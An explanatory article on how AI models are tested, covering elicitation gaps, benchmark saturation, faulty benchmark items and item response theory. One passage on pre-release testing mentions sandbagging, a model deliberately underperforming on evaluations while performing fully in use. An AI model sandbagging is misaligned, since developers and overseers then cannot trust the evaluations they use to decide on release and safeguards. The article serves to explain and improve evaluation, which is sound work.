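# Adaptive-Difficulty Evaluation and the Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in AI Models

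## What a test score shows and what it can miss

Adaptive-difficulty evaluation tests an AI model with questions that get harder or easier depending on how the model answers. Capability elicitation is the search for prompts, tools or further training that make a model perform better than it does by default. Both affect what can be concluded from a test score, particularly whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability being tested.

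### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training means adjusting the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network, and an algorithm corrects the weights when the network predicts that text badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a broad range of information but is not yet adapted to any particular use.

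The developer then post-trains the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on selected examples, such as good answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training program rewards some and penalises others. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

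Once training stops, a model's weights stay the same until someone resumes it. The model's output can still change a great deal with the wording of the request, the tools it can use and the amount of computing it may use before it answers. Two people with the same weights can therefore get very different results, which causes much of the trouble with test scores.

### How evaluators run and score a benchmark

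A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, each with a rule for scoring the answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *Best Practice* (2026), uses the term "evaluation protocol" for everything that surrounds the items: which of them to include, how to format them, how to query the model and how to score what comes back. (The Network has ten members, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union.)

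In a multiple-choice science test, the evaluator's program puts each question into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt usually includes a standing instruction, such as to reply with a single letter. The program sends the prompt and compares the model's reply with the correct letter. The score is the share of questions the model got right. When no program can check the answers, evaluators often have a second language model grade them using a written marking guide. A model can answer the same question differently from one trial to the next, so the Network advises several trials per question.

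Tasks such as fixing a program or researching a question on the web need more than one reply, so the evaluator runs the model inside a harness (also called a scaffold), which is software that gives it tools and memory and lets it try, look at the result and try again. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on five recent models, using a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing and file reading. On the harder tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best harness than with its worst. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; if those runs count as failures, the difference is 14 points. The simplest harness also had a different browsing tool from the other two, which may explain some of the difference. Even with a 14-point difference, either score alone would be a poor guide to the other.

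### What goes into a score

A model's test score depends on what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what the test can measure.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally uses "capability" for what a system can do and "propensity" for what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate the difference with two pots of money. A red pot holds $100, a blue pot holds $101, and the model has to pick the one with more money. A slight bias towards red is enough to make it fail. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, the bias has to be much stronger before the model fails. The wrong answer does not mean in either case that the model cannot compare two numbers. In their statistical treatment, more capability never lowers the chance of success, whereas a tendency can lower it by being too strong or too weak.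 They tested this on deliberately easy questions, where lack of ability would explain few of the errors, and found that tendencies and capabilities together predicted performance better than either did alone.

The boundary between skills and propensities is not sharp. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, equates capabilities with skills but acknowledges having no precise way to separate skills from propensities. In practice, refusal is probably the most common source of confusion. A model that refuses to explain how to break into a computer system gets the same zero as a model that doesn't know how.

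The test's own limits are easier to overlook because they look like facts about the model. Many studies report that trivial changes in wording change scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews findings that scores differed by up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning, and by 45 points between the best and worst prompt for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model now several generations old. Some of this variation may come from the marking. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports tests of seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each, and attributes much of the variation to scoring rules that rejected correct answers in unexpected words. When the researchers had a language model judge the meaning of the answers instead, the variation fell substantially. A low score under a rigid marking rule may therefore show only that the answers were in the wrong format.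 Language models also make mistakes as judges, so the Network wants evaluators to check a sample of their verdicts against human ones.

A test can also miss a difference between two models because of the items it contains, even when its marking is sound and its prompt is well chosen.

### A worked example

A hypothetical benchmark has 300 programming problems, of which 100 are easy, 100 are medium and 100 are hard. Model A is better at programming than model B, but both solve nearly all the easy problems and almost none of the hard ones.

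| | Easy | Middle | Hard | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 70% | 1% | 56.7% |
| Model B | 99% | 40% | 1% | 46.7% |
| Model B, changed prompt | 99% | 70% | 1% | 56.7% |

If the benchmark had contained only the easy and hard problems, the models in the first two rows would each have solved 100 out of 200, and an evaluator would have reported a tie at 50%. Adding a thousand more problems of the same two kinds would hardly help tell them apart. All the evidence that A is better is in the middle column, where it leads by 30 points, and on the full test that lead shrinks to 10.

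This is the error of badly matched difficulty. The International Network's guidance makes the same point more generally: benchmarks that are too easy or too hard are of no use for comparing models. It also tells evaluators to look out for saturation, when the best models all score near the top. Whether an item is too easy or too hard depends on the model taking it. The middle problems are informative about A and B, but a much stronger model would solve all of them and a much weaker one none. *Position* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes fitting the items to each model, as examiners have learned to do with people, instead of giving every model the same fixed test and averaging over all items. This requires a way to put item difficulty and model ability on one scale.

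In the third row, model B has the same weights but a new prompt, which asks it to plan its program and check it against an example before answering. Its score on the middle problems rises from 40% to 70%. B therefore already had the ability to solve those 30 extra problems, but the first test did not show it. This is the other error, in which a model has an ability it does not display. Better-matched items would not have fixed it, because under the old prompt even a test with a thousand problems of middle difficulty would have given a very precise estimate of about 40%.

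How the prompt was chosen affects how far the 70% can be trusted. If the person who rewrote the prompt tried fifty versions on these same problems and kept the best, part of the gain may be luck. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to try out prompts on one set of items and report results on another, and it counts failure to do so among the most common and most serious mistakes in this work.

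The third row also doesn't show that B is as good as A. Model A was tested only with the old prompt, and the new one might raise its score as much as it raised B's, or more, or not at all. Evaluators should use the same prompt for both models if they want to rank them under set conditions, and look for the best prompt for each if they want to know what each can do. A score obtained for one purpose may be useless for the other.

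Gains this large also occur in real evaluations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves its earlier reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations.

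### Latent capability, elicitation and the elicitation gap

Model B's extra 30 points came from a latent capability, which is something a model can do under some reachable condition but does not do by default. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a narrower definition. It counts a capability as present if the model's average score across a range of questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. The capability is latent if it can be brought out by prompting or by steering, which means altering the network's internal signals while it runs, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. The wording requirement is useful because it excludes a success that depends on one lucky phrase. The distinction based on training is harder to maintain, because a little further training sometimes seems to uncover an existing ability and sometimes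 clearly teaches a new one.

Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring a model's measured performance closer to the best it can reach. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, a harness that guides repeated attempts, and several copies of the model that criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. Other evaluators also use fine-tuning.

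The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's default score and its score after a stated elicitation effort:

gap(*e*) = score after effort *e* − default score

For model B, with the changed prompt as *e*, the gap on middle problems is 70 − 40 = 30 points. The definition has to include the effort because a week of work by a skilled team would give another value, and no amount of work proves that a further week would add nothing. Some writers use the same phrase for a larger quantity that nobody can calculate in advance. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), it means the difference between the developer's own measurement and what an outsider with a better harness or more computing power could get from the model. Under either definition, testers should report how they elicited a model's capabilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without this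 information is really a claim about one testing configuration.

### Why underestimates matter most before release

Test scores can also be too high. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice, partly because some models' training data included the test questions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, adds that estimates come out too high if evaluators wrongly blame a model's real failures on the test set-up. A company choosing a customer-service model should worry about overestimates at least as much as underestimates.

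A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release is in a different position. Suppose the 300 problems were about breaking into computer systems, and the developer had decided to add strict safeguards to any model that solved more than 60% of the middle ones. Model B solves 40%, so the developer releases it without them. A month later, a user finds the better prompt, and the score the developer relied on turns out to be 30 points too low. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall them. The opposite mistake, treating a harmless model as dangerous, costs money, causes delay, and keeps a useful product from people who want it, but the developer can correct it by testing again.

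A good score, honestly obtained, shows that a model can do at least that much, but developers deciding whether to release it need to know the most it can do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* defines the purpose of a capability evaluation as producing a number that the model's dangerous performance in actual use will not exceed. To treat a score as that upper limit, the developer has to argue that its own elicitation was at least as good as anything the model's users will manage. The essay gives a case where this is plausible, in which a hundred full-time contractors imitate the attempts of lone terrorists, whom they probably outnumber and outclass. But the contractors do not outclass everyone who might work on a model with public weights, and their result goes out of date as prompting and harnesses improve.

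At least one developer has accepted the principle. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer says it should extrapolate from the resources it uses for elicitation to those available to the people it fears might misuse the model. The reviewers scored this commitment at 75% and noted that the framework doesn't specify what those resources are.

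Apart from the risk from human attackers, the model itself might hold back in the test and perform fully in use. It might do so because an aversion to harmful tasks remains after training, or because it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on an evaluation). Comparing the testers' skill with the users' skill would not reveal this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. It lists as an open research problem how to infer efficiently that a model has abilities that testers fail to bring out in the laboratory.

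## When fixed benchmarks stop telling models apart

In the worked example, the easy and hard problems contributed almost nothing to the comparison between models A and B. A fixed benchmark also becomes less useful for comparing models as they improve, because each new generation solves more of the items, until the strongest models differ on only a handful.

### Saturation, stagnation and human-level performance

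*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are so close that chance could explain the differences and the best score is near the highest the benchmark allows. This ceiling may be below 100%, since some items have wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording. If the scores bunch together well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated but is not saturated.

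A stagnated benchmark can become useful again when a new type of model scores clearly higher than the rest. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract grid puzzles, in their slides on the paper. A saturated benchmark leaves no room for a new model to do this. It is often hard to tell whether a benchmark has stagnated or saturated, because few benchmarks come with a good estimate of their ceiling.

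Human-level performance, which some earlier writers used as the mark of saturation, does not reliably show that a benchmark has stopped telling models apart. Two chess programs can both beat every human player and still differ greatly in strength, which a match between them would show. Models can also get similar scores far below human level. And many benchmarks have no human score for comparison, or only a poorly measured one.

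### The saturation index

To put a number on this, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best model on a benchmark with the fifth best. Write *s*₁ and *s*₅ for their scores, as fractions between 0 and 1, and *m* for the number of items that count as evidence. Then

SE = √[ *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m* ]

R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly the gap that luck would typically produce between two equally good models. R is the observed gap divided by SE. S is the saturation index, which is 1 when the first and fifth models tie and falls towards 0 as they separate. The researchers call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

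The choice of *m* matters a great deal. Akhtar and colleagues do not use the full number of items, *n*. They use its square root, so that the size of the test does not dominate the result. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on 10,000 items. The square root of 10,000 is 100, which gives

SE = √(0.0736/100 + 0.09/100) ≈ 0.040

R = 0.02/0.040 ≈ 0.49

S = exp(−0.245) ≈ 0.78

The benchmark therefore counts as highly saturated. But the leading model answered 200 more questions correctly than the fifth, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. If the calculation uses all 10,000 items, the standard error is ten times smaller, R is about 4.9, and S is practically zero, so the same scores indicate almost no saturation.

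Many questions in a large benchmark resemble each other, and a model that fails one will probably fail similar ones, so there is some reason to discount the number of items. But taking the square root is only a convention, and it is a severe discount. The formula also treats the two scores as if the models had taken separate tests. Because they answered the same questions, a gap between their scores is usually more trustworthy than the formula indicates.

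Akhtar and colleagues work through five real benchmarks. The last column below applies their formulas to the same data with every item counted.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | S, as published | S, every item counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
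| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Three of the five have a published rating of high or very high, but only LiveBench would keep such a rating, and only barely. Ratings also changed in the researchers' own sensitivity check on all 60 benchmarks. When every item was counted, the order from most to least saturated stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means an identical order), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same one of five categories. The index therefore ranks benchmarks by saturation fairly well but doesn't reliably show how many are saturated.

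The index also measures only how close together the top scores are. Akhtar and colleagues estimate the ceiling as the best score so far, so the best model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although its leading models score only about 79%. The researchers interpret this as stagnation.

### Which benchmarks saturate

The 60 benchmarks are all text-based and come mainly from the technical reports of large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers rated 29 of them high or very high on the index, including 14 rated very high. Given the sensitivity check, "nearly half" is best read as the result of one reasonable convention. The count also includes stagnated benchmarks.

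When the researchers considered all the properties together, a benchmark's age and size were most consistently associated with saturation. Of the benchmarks released within the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests had lower saturation indices, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which is always smaller for a longer test with the same scores. In practice, extra items help distinguish models only if the models perform differently on them.

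Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. This is plausible because experts can write questions that shallow pattern-matching will not solve, but crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older, and the study could not fully separate the two effects. Multilingual benchmarks were on average 16 months younger than English ones, which made them look more durable. Open-ended questions lasted no longer than multiple-choice ones.

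The finding on private test sets, whose makers keep the questions or answers hidden, is the one most likely to mislead. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that secrecy slows saturation, and they reject the hypothesis that it does. But their sample had only four private benchmarks, compared with 56 public ones. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, chance alone would leave all four private ones unsaturated about one time in sixteen, so even that result would have missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The lack of an effect in this sample is therefore hardly any evidence that secrecy doesn't help. Secrecy also serves to keep the answers out of the models' training data.

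*Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) placed 12 models and each of 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty. The hardest items rarely rose above 1.0, while the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were well above 3.0. Those models are now out of date, and the same items would be even easier for stronger ones.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly models can saturate a very hard benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched it in July 2025 with 50 research-level mathematics problems, some of which can take specialists weeks to solve, and kept 48 of them private. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that month that OpenAI's o4-mini led with 6.3%, or about three problems.

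Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later put GPT-5 Pro at 13%, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a lead it described as not statistically significant. Epoch AI reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced 98% for the company's new model. The table behind that figure, which the software company Vellum reproduces, lists 97.6%.

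The first and last of these scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If correct answers to all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original set. The repairs may therefore explain some of the jump from 38% to 97.6%, but they cannot explain most of the rise since July 2025. Even if o4-mini had solved all 12 problems that Epoch later corrected and received no credit for them, it would still have solved little more than a third of the new set.

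OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to 28 of the original 48 private problems, with their solutions. If its models had learned those answers, they should do better on the 28 than on the 20 that Epoch holds back. GPT-5.2 Pro did worse on them, solving 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. GPT-5.4 Pro showed the same pattern, although the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison would reveal little about Astra, which solved 40 of the 41 private problems among the 43 new ones (97.6%), because with only one miss its scores on the two parts cannot differ much.

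The benchmark is only partly saturated by Akhtar and colleagues' definition, though OpenAI calls it saturated. The same table lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 at 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 73.2%, so the test can still separate Astra from Opus 5. It doesn't clearly separate Astra from the two Fable models, because the gap of four problems falls short of the usual 95% threshold even with every item counted. A model better than Astra could outscore it by at most one problem.

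### When the items are at fault

A benchmark can also stop separating models because its remaining items are broken. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. The model receives a bug report and has to fix the program, and hidden tests then check the result. Three engineers had reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months when OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description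 never mentions, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. Another task's description mentioned only one of the three issues that its tests checked.

That makes about 82 bad tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no correct solution could pass them, the true ceiling was near 84%, close to a leading score of 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it knew a detail the hidden tests required because it remembered the project's release notes. All three models that OpenAI probed, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Because faulty tests had lowered scores and memory had raised them, nobody could tell how much of the last few points was programming skill.

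The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, which are the most likely to be faulty. The other 362 tasks are not included in that figure. OpenAI also competes on this benchmark, so it has an interest in the benchmark's reputation, but it published examples that any programmer can check.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but later had to withdraw the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found that 27.4% of the tasks were broken, while a review by five engineers per task found 34.1%. By the lower estimate, 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. This may be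 partly because, although some of the faulty tests are too strict, others check so little that an incomplete repair passes.

### Tests too hard for every model

In July 2025 Tier 4 had the opposite problem. Wolf reported that Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 all scored 0% on it, which doesn't show that they were equally good at mathematics. Statisticians call this crowding of scores at the bottom a floor effect, and crowding near the top a ceiling effect.

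Scores at the floor can hide large differences between models. Suppose one model has a 0.1% chance of solving each problem on a 68-problem test and another has a 1% chance. The second is ten times as likely to solve each problem, but nearly half the time both will score zero. The saturation index can't reveal the difference either, because its formula divides zero by zero if the top five models all score 0%.

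*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests whether AI systems can prove or disprove 68 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. Systems must write each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems with a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%. With so few successes, one lucky proof would change the score by half.

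Such a test can stay in use for a long time because current scores leave so much room for improvement, but an evaluator who relies on it will see almost no change in scores while models go from hopeless to nearly able. Tier 4 was informative for most leading models only during the months when their scores were between its floor and its ceiling. A benchmark with a wide spread of difficulty stays useful for longer, but it asks every model many questions that are far too easy or too hard for it, so some researchers prefer to choose the questions for each model.

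### When saturation means that the task is solved

Some saturated benchmarks don't need replacing. If every model can add ten-digit numbers without error, they should all score near 100% on a test of ten-digit addition, and making the test harder would turn it into a test of something else. Akhtar and colleagues likewise regard saturation as neutral in itself, and as real progress when the benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined ability.

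It is hard to know whether those conditions hold. MATH-500 consists of mathematics problems with definite answers, and the five best models in the study scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The researchers list contamination, meaning that test questions have leaked into training data, as a known problem with the benchmark, so some of this apparent mastery may be memorization.

Even a sound set of items covers only part of the ability people have in mind. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 but solved only 3% of the Erdős problems. Besides being harder, the Erdős problems require a complete formal proof of something nobody has proved, whereas Tier 4 problems have answers that somebody already knows. That is much of the difference between a hard exercise and research, so the Tier 4 score is evidence that Astra can solve problems of that type, but not that it has mastered research mathematics.

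### Losing the upper bound

A saturated benchmark is a nuisance for a company choosing between two models, but it is a bigger problem for a developer that needs an upper limit on a model's dangerous abilities. To set that limit, the developer needs a test that is easier than the dangerous task and that the model still fails under good elicitation. Once the model passes, its ability could be slightly or far above the level of the test, and the score would be the same.

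Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic launched in February 2026, scored too high on the tests the company had used to rule out a worrying level of AI research ability in earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. They said no. They may well have been right, but they worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and outsiders cannot rerun their judgement as they could a benchmark.

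The Erdős benchmark shows that people can still write harder tests, but it depends on unusual conditions. Mathematics has a stock of famous unsolved problems, and computers can check the proofs. For other long tasks, evaluators usually need skilled people to attempt the work first to establish whether it is possible and how long it takes. Fifty new tasks of 32 hours each, with two specialists attempting each one, require 3,200 hours of work before anyone tests a model. If scores then rise as quickly as they did on Tier 4 or SWE-bench Pro, the test will provide an upper bound for perhaps a year. METR is likewise running out of long tasks to use in estimating how long a piece of work a model can complete. Evaluators can also run trials that compare people working with and without a model's help, but these can take months, and developers release new models faster than that.

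Faulty benchmark items can make models appear to have reached a limit when they haven't. In early 2026, a developer might have concluded from slow progress on SWE-bench Verified that models were nearing the limit of their programming ability, when faulty tests caused many of the remaining failures. A safety decision based on that plateau would have been too optimistic.

A developer may also have lost the bound because the model has become dangerous. In that case the test has worked, and a harder one would only confirm the result. To distinguish this case from a test that is no longer informative, evaluators need to know that the items are sound and that passing them requires the dangerous ability. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation on a benchmark with known faults the worst case, because it gives people false confidence that the question is settled.

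## Measuring question difficulty and model ability on one scale

A benchmark scored by the share of correct answers gives a model as much credit for an easy item as for a hard one. Item response theory, which examiners developed for testing people, accounts for differences in difficulty. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes the theory's purpose as finding a person's position on a scale for a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as knowledge or stress. The items have positions on the same scale. Researchers can apply the theory to AI by using a table of models' right and wrong answers to estimate each item's difficulty and each model's ability.

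### The two-parameter logistic model

The most common version in AI testing is a single formula:

p = logistic(a(θ − b)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that a model answers an item correctly, θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The logistic function turns any number into a probability. It is close to 0 for large negative numbers, 0.5 at zero, and close to 1 for large positive numbers.

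Ability and difficulty have the same units, and only the difference between them matters. When a model's ability θ equals an item's difficulty b, the model has a 50% chance of solving the item, whatever the item's discrimination a. Discrimination determines how quickly that chance changes as ability and difficulty move apart. A model one unit above an item's difficulty has a 62% chance of solving it if a is 0.5, 82% if a is 1.5, and 95% if a is 3.

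The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities the same. Researchers therefore usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so an ability of 1 means one standard deviation above the average of whichever models they used.

A simpler version gives every item the same discrimination. A richer one adds a floor c and a ceiling d:

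p = c + (d − c) × logistic(a(θ − b))

The floor allows for guessing, since a blind guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time. The ceiling allows for flawed items that even an excellent model may miss. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared these versions on eight safety benchmarks, using answers from up to 192 models. The version that assumes equal discrimination fitted badly on all eight. Under a lenient criterion, adding a floor improved the fit on only one benchmark, and under a stricter criterion it improved none, so the researchers kept the two-parameter formula. Multiple-choice tests, where guessing often works, might give a different result.

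### Estimating the numbers from a table of answers

The data are a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, containing 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program searches for the values of a, b and θ that make this table most probable, adjusting abilities and difficulties together because each depends on the other. An item that only the best models solve gets a high b. It also gets a high a if nearly every model above some ability level solves it and nearly every model below that level fails. For an item that weak models solve as often as strong ones, a is near zero. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many such items have wrong answer keys.

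Hofmann and colleagues calibrated their items on the published results of 102 models. Once that is done, testers can place a new model on the scale by holding the item values fixed and estimating only θ. Suppose it answers three items, all with a = 1.5 and with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and solves the two easier ones. For each candidate ability, the program multiplies the chances of the three observed results:

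- θ = −1: 0.50 × 0.18 × 0.95 = 0.09
- θ = 0: 0.82 × 0.50 × 0.82 = 0.33
- θ = 1: 0.95 × 0.82 × 0.50 = 0.39
- θ = 2: 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.18 = 0.17

The estimate is about θ = 0.6, where the product is highest. If the model had saturated the test by solving all three items, the product would keep rising as θ increased, and there would be no best value. Researchers get a finite estimate in such cases by adding a prior, an assumption made in advance that extreme abilities are rare, but the estimate then depends heavily on that assumption.

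Estimates for items have the same problem when few models have answered them. If an item perfectly separates the strong models from the weak ones, its estimated discrimination grows without limit. This is more likely to happen by chance with few test-takers, and AI evaluations usually have far fewer than human exams do. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and checked them in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination, compared with 68% when the estimates used suitable priors.

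### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how much one answer narrows the estimate of ability. For the two-parameter formula it is

I = a²p(1 − p)

In this formula, the signal is how fast the chance of success changes with ability, ap(1 − p), and the noise is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, p(1 − p). An item's information is the square of the signal divided by the noise, or a²p(1 − p). Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.2 therefore requires about 25 units of information.

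For a model with θ = 1 and items with a = 1.5, the numbers are:

| Difficulty b | Chance of solving | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98.9% | 0.024 | 1,023 |
| −1 | 95.3% | 0.102 | 246 |
| 0 | 81.8% | 0.336 | 75 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.563 | 45 |
| 2 | 18.2% | 0.336 | 75 |

Forty-five well-matched items measure ability as precisely as more than a thousand that are far too easy. Guessing makes even well-matched items less informative. If a model has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, an item at b = 1 provides 0.34 units of information instead of 0.56, so the tester needs 75 items instead of 45.

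Anyone who writes a fixed benchmark has to choose the ability levels at which it will be most informative. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test whose questions all have similar difficulty is very sensitive, but only to models near that level. Spreading the questions over a wide range of difficulty leaves few at each level, which makes the results noisy.

Selecting the most informative items can improve even a fixed test. Zhou and colleagues ranked the stronger models using the 1,000 most informative items from their pool of 41,871. The rank correlation with a ranking based on human preferences was 0.90, compared with 0.24 for the full pool. These figures are consistent with a ranking of seven models, in which case the full-pool ranking differed from the human-preference ranking on eight of the 21 pairs, and the selected-item ranking on only one. The improvement is large, but the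 sample is small, and the ranked models were among the 12 used to estimate the items' properties, so the result doesn't show whether the selected items would rank new models equally well.

### One ability or several

The formula gives each model a single θ but doesn't specify what θ measures. It implies that two models with the same θ have the same chance of answering any given item correctly, which is false if one is better at programming and the other at history.

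In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined this using results from a public leaderboard of language models. The usual statistical methods for finding abilities behind test scores produced one dominant factor, which looked like a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better on almost everything, so their scores rise together even on tasks that need different skills. In Kearns's alternative statistical model, size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores, and the model allows for measurement error. It fitted the data better for its complexity than the standard model of hidden abilities. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than methods based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance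 to model size.

Kearns's result is consistent with general ability being real, since larger models may be better at most things. But a high score on a mathematics scale is weak evidence of a specifically mathematical skill if model size alone would have predicted that score.

The case against a single dimension is clearer on safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%. They interpret the three as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless ones that look suspicious, so averaging both scores into one safety score would hide the conflict. But these benchmarks mostly measure what models tend to do, and tests of skill may fit a single scale better.

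Zhou and colleagues put 11 benchmarks on one scale, including ones for Chinese general knowledge, programming and mathematics. Two of them, MMLU and HellaSwag, supply 58% of the items, so the ability estimate depends heavily on what those two test. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results from a joint scale than from a separate one for each benchmark, and allowing several abilities didn't help. A developer worried about one dangerous skill has a reason to prefer a separate scale for it, because further training can raise that skill well above the model's general level.

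### Independent answers

The formula also assumes that once a model's ability is known, its answer to one question gives no further information about its answer to another. Questions about the same passage violate this assumption, as do problems written from one template. A model that misreads the passage may get every question about it wrong.

Suppose the 45 well-matched items in the table were really nine problems, each in five near-identical versions that the model always solves or fails together. The tester would report a standard error of 0.2, but the nine independent answers would provide only 5.1 units of information, so the true standard error would be about 0.44. Akhtar and colleagues discounted the number of items in their saturation index for the same reason, though their square root was a cruder correction.

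Models can also be near-copies of each other. If 20 of the models in a calibration table come from the same base model, they probably share many of its mistakes, so they provide less evidence about the items than 20 unrelated models would.

### Dependence on the calibration models

If the formula were exactly right, the items' relative difficulties would be the same whichever models researchers used to estimate them. Only the zero and the unit of the scale would change. With real models this holds at best approximately. An item whose answer has leaked into recent training data is hard for older models and easy for newer ones. Giving every model a calculator makes long multiplication easy but leaves a history question as hard as before. An item's difficulty is therefore specific to a group of models and a way of running them.

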